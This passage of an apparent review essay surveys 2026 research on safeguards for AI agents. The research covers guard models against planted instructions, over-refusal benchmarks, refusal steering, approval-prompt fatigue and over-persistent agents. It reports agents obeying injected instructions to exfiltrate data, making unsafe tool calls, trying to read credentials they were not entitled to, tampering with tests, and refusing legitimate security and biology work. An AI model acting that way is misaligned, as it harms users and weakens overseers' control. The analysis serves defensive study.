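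Returning the criticism to the model that wrote the answer did not reduce usefulness, but only 60% of the answers then met the standard. Much of the shortfall came from criteria such as transparency and accountability, which nearly all the models' answers fail. On the five criteria the researchers consider fixable, 87% passed.

Verma and colleagues tested checks on tool calls by running four models through 400 scenarios. The agents carried out unsafe calls in 10.6% of runs with no checks, 7.7% with a check before each call, and 7.1% when the agent could also revise a blocked plan. The drop from 10.6% to 7.1% was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the extra benefit of revision was not. The false-block rate was about 2%, and the checks had no measurable effect on how many tasks the agents completed.

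That result needs two qualifications. About two-thirds of the unsafe calls still went through, and a check that blocks so few calls tends not to disrupt much work. The improvement was smaller in system administration, the area closest to the shop's deployment work, where unsafe runs fell only from 21.5% to 16.5%. The paper also gives inconsistent completion rates, with 70% to 71% at every level of checking in the text but 34% to 38% in a figure caption. If the lower figures are right, the agents were already failing most of their tasks, which left less work for the checks to disrupt.

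Correction has a clearer advantage when an attacker has contaminated a legitimate task. Suppose the shop's agent reads a log containing a planted instruction to upload the customer records. A filter that treats the whole task as unsafe prevents the theft but leaves the release broken. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIAD, a system designed to keep the legitimate part of the task. Its guard, a small language model, reads each plan before the agent acts and returns one of three decisions.

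- "Proceed" lets the action run.
- "Update" sends the agent an explanation of what is wrong and asks for a new plan, up to three times. In the shop, the agent would drop the upload and continue the repair.
- "Refuse" ends a task whose whole purpose is harmful.

Sun and colleagues trained the guard on examples of all three decisions, then tested it on ordinary tasks with planted instructions. Across four agents, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 10%, and completion of the original tasks rose from 28% to 69%. The table compares guards within TRIAD on one agent, Qwen3-32B, with the instructions planted in a tool's output.

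| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed | Runs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 2% | 0% |
| TS-Guard, trained to rate the safety of tool calls | 4% | 1% | 95% |
| TRIAD's guard before its training | 5% | 5% | 89% |
| TRIAD's guard after its training | 6% | 62% | 14% |

A test that counted only successful attacks would rank TS-Guard first, although it left the agent almost useless.

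Averaged over all four agents and both places where the researchers planted instructions, the training raised completed tasks from 26% to 69% and successful attacks from 5.5% to 10.4%. That is between eight and nine extra completed tasks for each extra successful attack. This exchange is worthwhile if the attack only posts a silly message, but not if it steals the shop's customer records. A company could reasonably use TRIAD for the repair and keep an enforced rule against sending customer data anywhere.

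TRIAD also takes longer, because the guard reads every plan and the agent has to rewrite some of them. How much it helps depends partly on the agent. When the planted text came through a tool, TRIAD raised the share of tasks GPT-5.1 completed only from 70% to 73%, though it reduced successful attacks from 27% to 11%.

### When agents refuse legitimate work

Developers train models to refuse by showing them examples of requests to decline. The model then has to recognise new requests of the same kind, and it over-refuses when it mistakes legitimate requests for ones it should decline. A chat user can rephrase a refused question, but an agent may be working alone, and a refusal partway through a task can leave it unfinished.

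Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, measured over-refusal in 13 models over long interactions, averaging about 15 turns. The agents worked in simulated settings such as finance and software operations, where a written policy determined which actions were allowed. Some simulated users had legitimate goals. Others pushed towards a forbidden action and adapted their approach to the agent's replies. These are five of the models:

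| Model | Unsafe outcomes | Over-refusal | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 7% | 94% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 10% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 17% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 30% | 69% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 33% | 61% |

Of the 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rates of both over-refusal and unsafe outcomes, and Mistral Large 3 had the highest. Most of the others ranked in much the same order on both measures. Frequent refusal is thus often a sign that a model is poor at telling legitimate work from unsafe work. Claude Opus 4.6, the main exception, was safer than nearly all the others but refused much more legitimate work than similarly safe models.

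The exact percentages warrant some caution. Llama-3.3-70B cannot have completed 97% of the tasks and over-refused 10% of the same tasks, so the two columns are apparently percentages of different totals. Asif and colleagues also describe their findings as preliminary.

Most agents, however, err towards acting. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline or question the other. The reason to stop might be a missing detail, conflicting evidence or a failed tool. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those they should decline or question. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at stopping (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

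These figures suggest that training models to refuse more would address a real weakness, if it taught them when to stop. The figures do not isolate over-refusal, however, because an agent can also fail a legitimate task through incompetence. High stakes alone did not make the models more careful. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of cases where the task would change something and 61.8% of cases where it only required information.

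One test case shows how an enforced rule can make up for this. Three models tried to send a simulated $5 million bank transfer when they should have stopped, and the transfer failed only because the account did not hold enough money. The balance check, which was unrelated to AI safety, worked regardless of what the models had concluded about the request.

### What happens when refusal is simply made stronger

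A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still act on it when given tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) tested five models on matching requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. All five models were fairly small or old, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B.

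Gupta and colleagues then tried to strengthen refusal inside the models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a direction associated with refusal. Then they added varying amounts of this direction to the activations, a technique called steering, while the model decided whether to call a tool.

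Steering could stop most unsafe calls, but it also stopped most harmless ones. In Mistral and Llama, steering strongly enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless calls. In Gemma-3-27B, the strongest steering that still produced coherent text reduced the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe calls from 12% to 4%, but removed 82% of harmless calls. Steering mainly changed whether the models acted at all and did not lead them to choose safer calls. Wherever a model still used tools on more than a tenth of the harmful requests, over half of the calls it made were unsafe.

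Milder steering worked better in Mistral, where it reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without affecting harmless tool use. Steering is also much cruder than training, which can show a model both what to refuse and what to allow. The experiment gives a reason to avoid increasing a model's general tendency to refuse, but it doesn't show that every safer model must lose 80% of its useful work.

### The cost to defensive security

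Someone protecting a computer system has to ask many of the questions an attacker would ask, such as how a piece of malware survives a restart. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes vague answers that avoided useful detail.

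The refusals mainly affected the most urgent work. Models refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (closing off ways into a system), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, 18.9% of those about responding to an incident, and none of those to analyse logs. The shop's assistant would be able to find traces of an intruder in the server logs but would often refuse to help keep the intruder out.

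The AI models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. But a statistical model based only on whether a prompt contained such words or a claim of authorisation predicted refusals barely better than chance. One based on a numerical representation of the prompt's whole meaning did much better. The AI models were apparently reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests, so replacing a few suspicious words might not have reduced refusals.

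Saying that the work was authorised probably made models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of those that did not. Students may have explained themselves more often when a request was sensitive, which could account for some of the gap. But when the researchers removed the explanations from the same requests, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

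Attackers make such claims too, which gives a model good reason to ignore them. It doesn't justify treating them as evidence against the user, as these models did. Campbell and colleagues fear that the problem will be particularly bad for security agents, because their standing instructions often say that they are authorised to analyse threats. They did not test agents, and the three models they tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B) all date from 2024. The study is therefore better evidence of how over-refusal arises than of how often it occurs in current models.

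Similar false blocks still happened in 2026, though they may have come from a separate safeguard rather than the model itself. Mike Loukides, who writes for O'Reilly Radar, had used Claude for months to produce a daily digest of technology news. The task stopped working on Claude Sonnet 5, with an error message that referred to safeguards against cyberattacks. When he asked Claude about it, the likely cause seemed to be his description of one news site, which mentioned vulnerabilities and exploits. He reworded the description and the task ran in a new session, but the old session remained blocked whatever he typed. Claude said the safeguard judges the whole conversation, so the old wording still counted. If so, a single false block can make an agent lose all the context it has built up.

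### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

When a request to Claude Fable 5 is flagged, Anthropic sometimes passes it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), smaller AI systems check for restricted biology requests and harmful outputs. If one of them flags something, Claude Opus 5 (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead of Fable 5. Offensive cybersecurity requests also trigger the safeguards.

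Rerouting a wrongly blocked request does less harm than refusing it. Someone who asks what a blood test result means still gets an answer, and Opus 5 may answer just as well. A security engineer who needs the stronger model benefits much less. Rerouting can also make it unclear which model did the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

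Anthropic's published figures give some idea of how often these safeguards block harmless requests, though none of them is a false-block rate. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* reports Anthropic's early estimate that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. That figure includes correct blocks, and it averages over users who never mention biology or security. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so the false-block rate for harmless biology questions must have been close to 100% at first.

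In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology safeguard's rules to allow more harmless uses, and the number of switches in its tests fell by about 85%. If nearly all the newly allowed requests were harmless, as the company intended, at least five in six of the earlier switches had been false alarms. In Fable 5, professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggers a switch.

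Blocking in cybersecurity has probably improved less. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company charges for requests blocked before any output only in the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. As of September 2026, these were biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of frontier language models. Cybersecurity is not on the list, which suggests that its false-positive rate is higher.

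Anthropic accepted these losses knowingly. In its guide for developers, it calls the safeguards ["deliberately conservative"] and says it tuned them first to resist circumvention. For biology, the company argues that Fable 5 could give someone building a weapon help they could not find elsewhere, and that skilled attackers disguise such work as ordinary research. The potential harm is so great that, under the threshold rule, even a small suspicion justifies a block.

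Anthropic also argues that a precise safeguard takes many rounds of testing, and that waiting for one would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. A broad safeguard let most users have the model at once, but it wrongly blocked biologists and security workers. This is a fair defence of a temporary measure, but it gets weaker the longer the false blocks last, because the choice is then no longer between a broad safeguard and a short delay.

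Campbell and colleagues object that such restrictions favour attackers, who can choose models without safeguards while defenders use restricted ones. How true this is depends on the task. Restricting the most capable models hinders attackers if only those models can help with the attack. But if an unrestricted model can do the job nearly as well, as it probably can for many routine security questions, a refusal mostly hinders defenders.

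Checking who is asking could reduce the losses without removing the protection. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program to reduce interruptions to legitimate security work, and a similar programme gives life science professionals models with more permissive biology safeguards. These programmes suit security firms and research laboratories that can apply in advance, but they do little for the shop's engineer, who finds an intruder on the server at night and needs help before morning.

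## Approval prompts and the limits of human attention

An approval prompt lets the user decide whether an agent's action goes ahead. Filters, enforced rules and trained refusals make that decision without consulting the user, who may know things that software cannot look up, such as which of two databases an online shop still needs. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined.

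Requiring approval for every action can prevent less harm than a filter that rarely prompts the user, even though requiring approval seems stricter. People approve nearly every request they see, and many eventually switch the prompts off.

### What a prompt demands of the person

In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026), people took a median of 16 seconds to decide on a conventional approval prompt. At that pace, the shop's engineer would need about 54 minutes to approve all 200 tool calls in the repair. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) complained that the tool stops being faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

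If 2 of the 200 calls are harmful, "allow" is the right answer 99% of the time. The engineer gets almost no practice at refusing and has good reason to expect the next prompt to be harmless.

Reading a prompt carefully may not help either, because it usually shows a command rather than its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's Codex. A user asked it to replace one word in a file, and the prompt displayed a script that checked for the file, edited it and then searched it. Few people would check such a script line by line. When a short command runs a script, both a person and a filter can learn little about its effects from the command alone.

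Like a permission setting, a prompt about a single action can miss harm that comes from a sequence of actions. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Planted text leads the agent to copy individual invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report. The prompt shows a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file, so the user can't tell from it that the file contains the invoice rows they had forbidden.

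### Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people catch dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They used Claude Code in an environment set up for the test. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode.

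The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Requiring both auto mode and a tester to approve each command would have raised the share stopped in this test only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

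Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but it may not be the whole cause. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who approve without reading get through more prompts, which would make them more common among those who reached the fiftieth.

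Even testers who had seen few prompts approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue from the session cannot explain most of the failures. They may have brought the habit of clicking "allow" from their ordinary work, or they may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

The study's main weakness is that the testers had no code, customers or job at risk. Someone whose own database was at risk would probably look harder, so the 13.6% figure is probably too low for people working on their own systems. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful, but they did not know that their answers to prompts were what mattered. Chance is not a serious concern, as the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way.

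The commands may also have favoured the filter. A clearly dangerous command that replaces the agent's real request probably has little to do with the task, and a filter can recognise it without knowing exactly what the user wanted. Auto mode did much worse on the vague requests that Ji and colleagues wrote. Users know what they meant, so they might have a real advantage there. Anthropic, which sells the filter, did not test that case.

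Participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt. However, half the requests were unsafe, and each person judged only 12. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but people who keep finding problems have good reason to keep looking, so a test with so many unsafe requests is likely to make human review look better than it would be in the shop.

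### What Claude Code users do with prompts

Anthropic also reports that people using Claude Code in their own work approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. The company takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many users click through without reading.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refuses exactly the harmful ones would approve 99.9%. The comparison with plans does show that users are willing to say no to Claude. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, including the choice of method, so a high rejection rate does not prove that they would catch a dangerous step in a plan.

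Users' settings are more revealing:

- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
- Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a programming language's interpreter, which can do almost anything a shell can.
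- 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Without a filter, these users would often have no check at all. Some may have been working in a sandbox, where skipping prompts can be sensible, but Anthropic does not say how many. Still, a company that requires approval for everything cannot assume its staff will keep that setting. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks.

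Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. It covered sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and included only account holders who had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

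These percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 auto mode sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 3,000 of the auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then appear in 63 flagged manual sessions and 72 flagged auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse despite its lower percentage. Anthropic does not report how often each kind of session was flagged. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

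The same problem affects a claim about productivity. At business customers that adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more code changes. Fewer interruptions could plausibly cause some of that difference, but developers who already produce a lot of code have the most to gain from switching, so they may be more likely to switch.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is reasonable because the filter misses some dangerous commands, but the tester study gives little reason to expect an ordinary approval prompt to be enough.

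### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have been made to. The reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covered 13 agent products. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt did not give enough information for a sound decision.

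One user of the coding tool Cursor wanted its agent to remove duplicate files, but the tool's deletion protection blocked this legitimate task. The user could only turn the protection off entirely, and did so. With the protection still off, the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Public reports cannot show how often prompts fail, because nobody files a report when a prompt works. The software around the model was a more common weak point than the user, contributing to 218 reports, while the model itself contributed to 168. The study does show that uninformative prompts and switched-off prompts have led to losses in real use.

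Developers describe similar habits. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another stops reading when a deadline is close.

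Respondents were describing their own behaviour, and probably made it sound better than it was. Practitioners with strong views on permissions may also have been more likely to take part. But the answers suggest that people pay attention selectively. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests.

Reviewing code carefully does not seem to make developers careful about approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who did not. This may be because heavy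 users hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, but the result gives little support to the idea that warning people about the risks will make them read the prompts.

### More informative prompts

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when the prompt contains more information. They divided 80 volunteers equally among four prompt designs. Each person judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

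| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

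In the invoice scenario, the last design shows the reviewer the exact words of the user's instruction to send totals only. It also shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor, so the reviewer no longer has to work this out from a log.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it better is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the last design reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range is from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

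Better prompts also have drawbacks. The last design took about twice as long to read as the short description, and people refused 14% of safe requests instead of 8%. The shop's engineer would spend nearly two hours reading 200 of these prompts. Prompts this detailed are practical only if the agent asks for approval far less often.

The source of the prompt's text also matters, because a compromised agent can describe its own action misleadingly. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) had 15 language models approve or refuse requests. The models refused 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when separate software built the prompt from the actual tool call. With the software-built prompts, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test used obvious placeholder text instead of a real message. Without those cases,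 the rate was about 2%. People may read less thoroughly than these models did, but even careful readers can't notice details that the prompt leaves out.

### Rules that users write in advance

A reusable rule lets the user decide once instead of at every prompt. The engineer might set rules that always allow the agent to read logs and never allow it to delete backups. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who did not work in software.

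The participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. It attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks it had been given, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three arrangements:

- One group approved or denied every action.
- In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant.
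- The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | Asked every time | Model review first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
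| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Approval rate when asked about an excessive action | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group with rules was the least protected, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still went to a prompt. Of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

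Some of the "ask" rules were understandable, because a single category could contain both necessary and unnecessary purchases. But every attempt to read private information was excessive, so "never" would have blocked all of those attempts without blocking any necessary action. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

This group's high approval rate is harder to explain. Those who chose "never" faced fewer prompts, so the people left to answer may have been more permissive. That cannot explain the whole gap, because even if everyone who was not asked would have refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, well above the 40% in the group asked every time. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's experiment cannot test this explanation, although participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

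The study is limited because nobody's money or messages were at stake and because Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with rules. The result was similar, however, among the 94 participants from the initial, fully randomised sample. The difference from the group with model review was not statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since users are entitled to accept extra help. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as excessive because the task had not included it.

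Yan's results show that offering "ask" as a middle option can leave users with nearly all the decisions they started with. Participants wrote too few firm rules for the results to show that such rules fail. Yan suggests showing people which actions a rule would leave for them to decide, and offering narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one regular recipient.

Software could also propose rules based on what a user has approved before. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or deadline pressure instead of a real preference, so a system that learns from them could make careless approvals permanent. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on an "always allow" button widens what the agent may do, and that current products have no systematic way to narrow it again.

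### Asking about fewer actions

Another option is to ask only about actions with serious consequences, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. This can catch more harm than asking about everything if people pay more attention to the prompts that remain. Let s be the share of harmful actions that still trigger a prompt, and suppose that the others run unchecked. Then:

- harm caught by asking about everything = catch rate with many prompts
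- harm caught by asking selectively = s × catch rate with few prompts

Asking for approval selectively catches more harmful actions than asking every time if the share of harmful actions that prompts cover is greater than the catch rate with many prompts divided by the catch rate with few. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of dangerous commands after many prompts and about 17% after few. If the number of prompts caused that whole difference, selective prompts would catch more as long as they covered more than 5/17, or about 29%, of the harmful actions.

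This condition is easy to meet, but the result could still be poor. Even if every harmful action triggered a prompt, reviewers with a 17% catch rate would miss 83% of those actions. If an agent asks for approval less often, its prompts have to be more informative, and a filter or an enforced rule has to cover the actions that no longer trigger a prompt.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who gets tired. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 prompts. The catch rate then falls by 2 percentage points with each further prompt, until it reaches 20%. Prompting the reviewer for all 125 actions in the test let 57% of the dangerous ones run. The best policy prompted the reviewer for 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones run. When the reviewer could handle 50 prompts before tiring, the best policy prompted for 72%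 of the actions.

Turan chose these numbers rather than measuring them in people, and the assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect is far from what Anthropic observed. The simulation shows how more oversight could make a system less safe, but the shop cannot use it to work out how many prompts are too many.

Kodathala and colleagues ran a similar simulation, in which each prompt during a session of ten tasks made the reviewer more likely to approve the next one. Under their central assumptions, attacks succeeded in the following shares of sessions:

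| When the agent asked | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Never | 62% |
| About every action | 35% |
| Only about amounts of money and new payees | 31% |

The selective policy did slightly better than asking about everything, but it failed differently. Of its 31% failure rate, 25 percentage points came from actions that ran without a prompt and only about 6 from attacks that the reviewer approved. The shop could reduce the failures from unprompted actions with an enforced rule or a filter, without taking up more of the engineer's attention.

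These fatigue parameters are also assumptions, and Kodathala and colleagues found that changing them changes which policy performs best. The four-point advantage of selective prompts is therefore weak evidence that they work better. Using some prompts instead of none has a much larger benefit, but that benefit also depends on how the simulated reviewer behaves.

Users cannot always choose such a middle course. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could neither inspect nor control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode prompted users about every action subject to a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve any of these actions in advance.

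### Approving plans and finished work

A person can approve the agent's plan before it starts instead of approving each action. The shop's engineer would read a one-page plan to compare two releases, correct a configuration file and retry the deployment. If the plan also included clearing the old database, the engineer could object before any work began. The 39% rejection rate in Claude Code suggests that people do engage with plans.

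A plan restricts an agent only if something holds the agent to it. An agent that finds a new problem partway through may need to depart from what the engineer approved, and a vague step such as "clean up old files" does little to limit what the agent can do. The software could prompt the engineer again before the agent takes a consequential action that the plan did not include. A few checkpoints during the task may also help. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake may already have spoiled the later work.

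When an agent's work can be undone, the user can also review it after the agent has finished. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds all of an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It shows the agent what each command changed so that the agent can undo its own mistakes. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, and interrupted the user less often.

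The user then reviews what happened to the files instead of guessing what a command might do. But a final review can fail too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. They often missed the defects but were still highly confident, because they ran generic checks or misread the evidence. A long list of changed files could mislead the shop's engineer in the same way, especially if most of the changes are correct.

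Like Caper, YoloFS cannot reverse everything. If an agent has read a password, for example, rejecting its changes will not undo that. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files and saves the answer if the user chooses. In the shop, the engineer might see one prompt about the file that holds the payment password, and later a summary of all the agent's changes.

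## What agents do when a restriction blocks the task

A blocked tool call, a denied approval prompt or a missing permission can leave an agent with an unfinished task. If the agent then finds a permitted route or hands the task to a person, the restriction has worked. If it repeats the same attempt, it wastes time, and if it looks for a way around the restriction, the risk may only have shifted to another route. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the outcome depends on the model and on whether the agent has an honest way to stop and has been told that stopping is acceptable.

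### Why an agent keeps going

Developers train many coding agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior led to success on attempted tasks. Success often means code that passes the task's tests. If nothing else counts, an accurate report that the task is impossible scores no better than a failed guess. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowing When to Stop* that this training has a side effect they call over-persistence, in which the agent keeps working after its own attempts have shown that it cannot finish alone. They see the same habit in developer-reported incidents where agents went past the limits of their environments.

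An agent should usually keep trying when it meets an ordinary fault, for example by installing a missing software package or retrying a failed download, but a deliberate restriction can look just like such a fault. When the online shop's agent tries to restart a server and gets a "permission denied" message, the engineer may have forgotten to grant the permission, or the shop may not want agents restarting servers. Trying another account would solve the problem if the engineer forgot, but it would break a rule if the shop withheld the permission on purpose.

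Chen and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without such rewards, so their explanation is plausible but untested. Greater ability alone does not seem to fix the problem. In the paired tasks on acting and stopping, Liu and colleagues found that a model's skill at stopping was largely independent of its skill at finishing tasks.

### What happens once help is clearly needed

To measure over-persistence, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called ImpasseBench. They took 102 software repair tasks that an agent could normally attempt without help and introduced twelve kinds of obstacle, which call for different responses:

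- Six are lasting barriers, such as source files that the agent may not edit. The agent should try the obvious remedies and then report what help it needs.
- Three prevent the agent from testing its repair, though it can still write one. It should save the repair and state that it is untested.
- Two are temporary faults that clear after one or two failed calls, so the agent should try again.
- In the last, the reported bug does not exist, and the agent should say so.

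Eight models produced 19,371 runs of at most 80 steps each. For every obstacle except the temporary faults, a written rule defined when the agent had seen enough to know what was wrong. With a protected source file, for example, the agent must have been denied when it tried to open or change the file, and must also have either seen who owns the file or failed to change its permissions. Software located that step in each run, which made it possible to distinguish giving up too early from continuing too long.

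When a task needed outside help, the agents gathered enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and 33.5% of the runs used all 80 steps.

Some of those later attempts were unsafe. In 3.8% of the runs, an agent tried to guess or read credentials it had no right to use, or interfered with the existing tests. This figure includes failed attempts.

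Chen and colleagues conclude that over-persistence drives these unsafe requests, since every one came after the agent had sufficient evidence. This timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because about nine-tenths of an 80-step run comes after that point. Differences between models also complicate the link. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of steps in 90.4% of its runs but made an unsafe request in only 0.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol never ran out of steps but made one in 4.1%. A cap on attempts, such as auto mode's limit on repeated denials, can therefore save time without reliably preventing unsafe behaviour.

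### Giving the agent a way to ask for help

Escalation means handing a blocked task to a person and explaining what blocked it. Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with a tool that let the agent do this. The agent files a ticket describing the obstacle, what it tried, what help it needs and when work could resume, and the run then ends. They also added instructions to use the tool for lasting problems that the agent could not solve itself.

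They compared 4,271 pairs of runs in which the agent gathered sufficient evidence both with and without the tool. The share that ran out of steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe requests fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The table shows results for each model across all its runs with lasting barriers.

| Model | Ran out of steps, without tool | Ran out of steps, with tool | Unsafe requests, without tool | Unsafe requests, with tool | Filed a ticket |
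|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 4.1% | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 1% | 4.2% | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49% | 12% | 18.0% | 4.4% | 82% |
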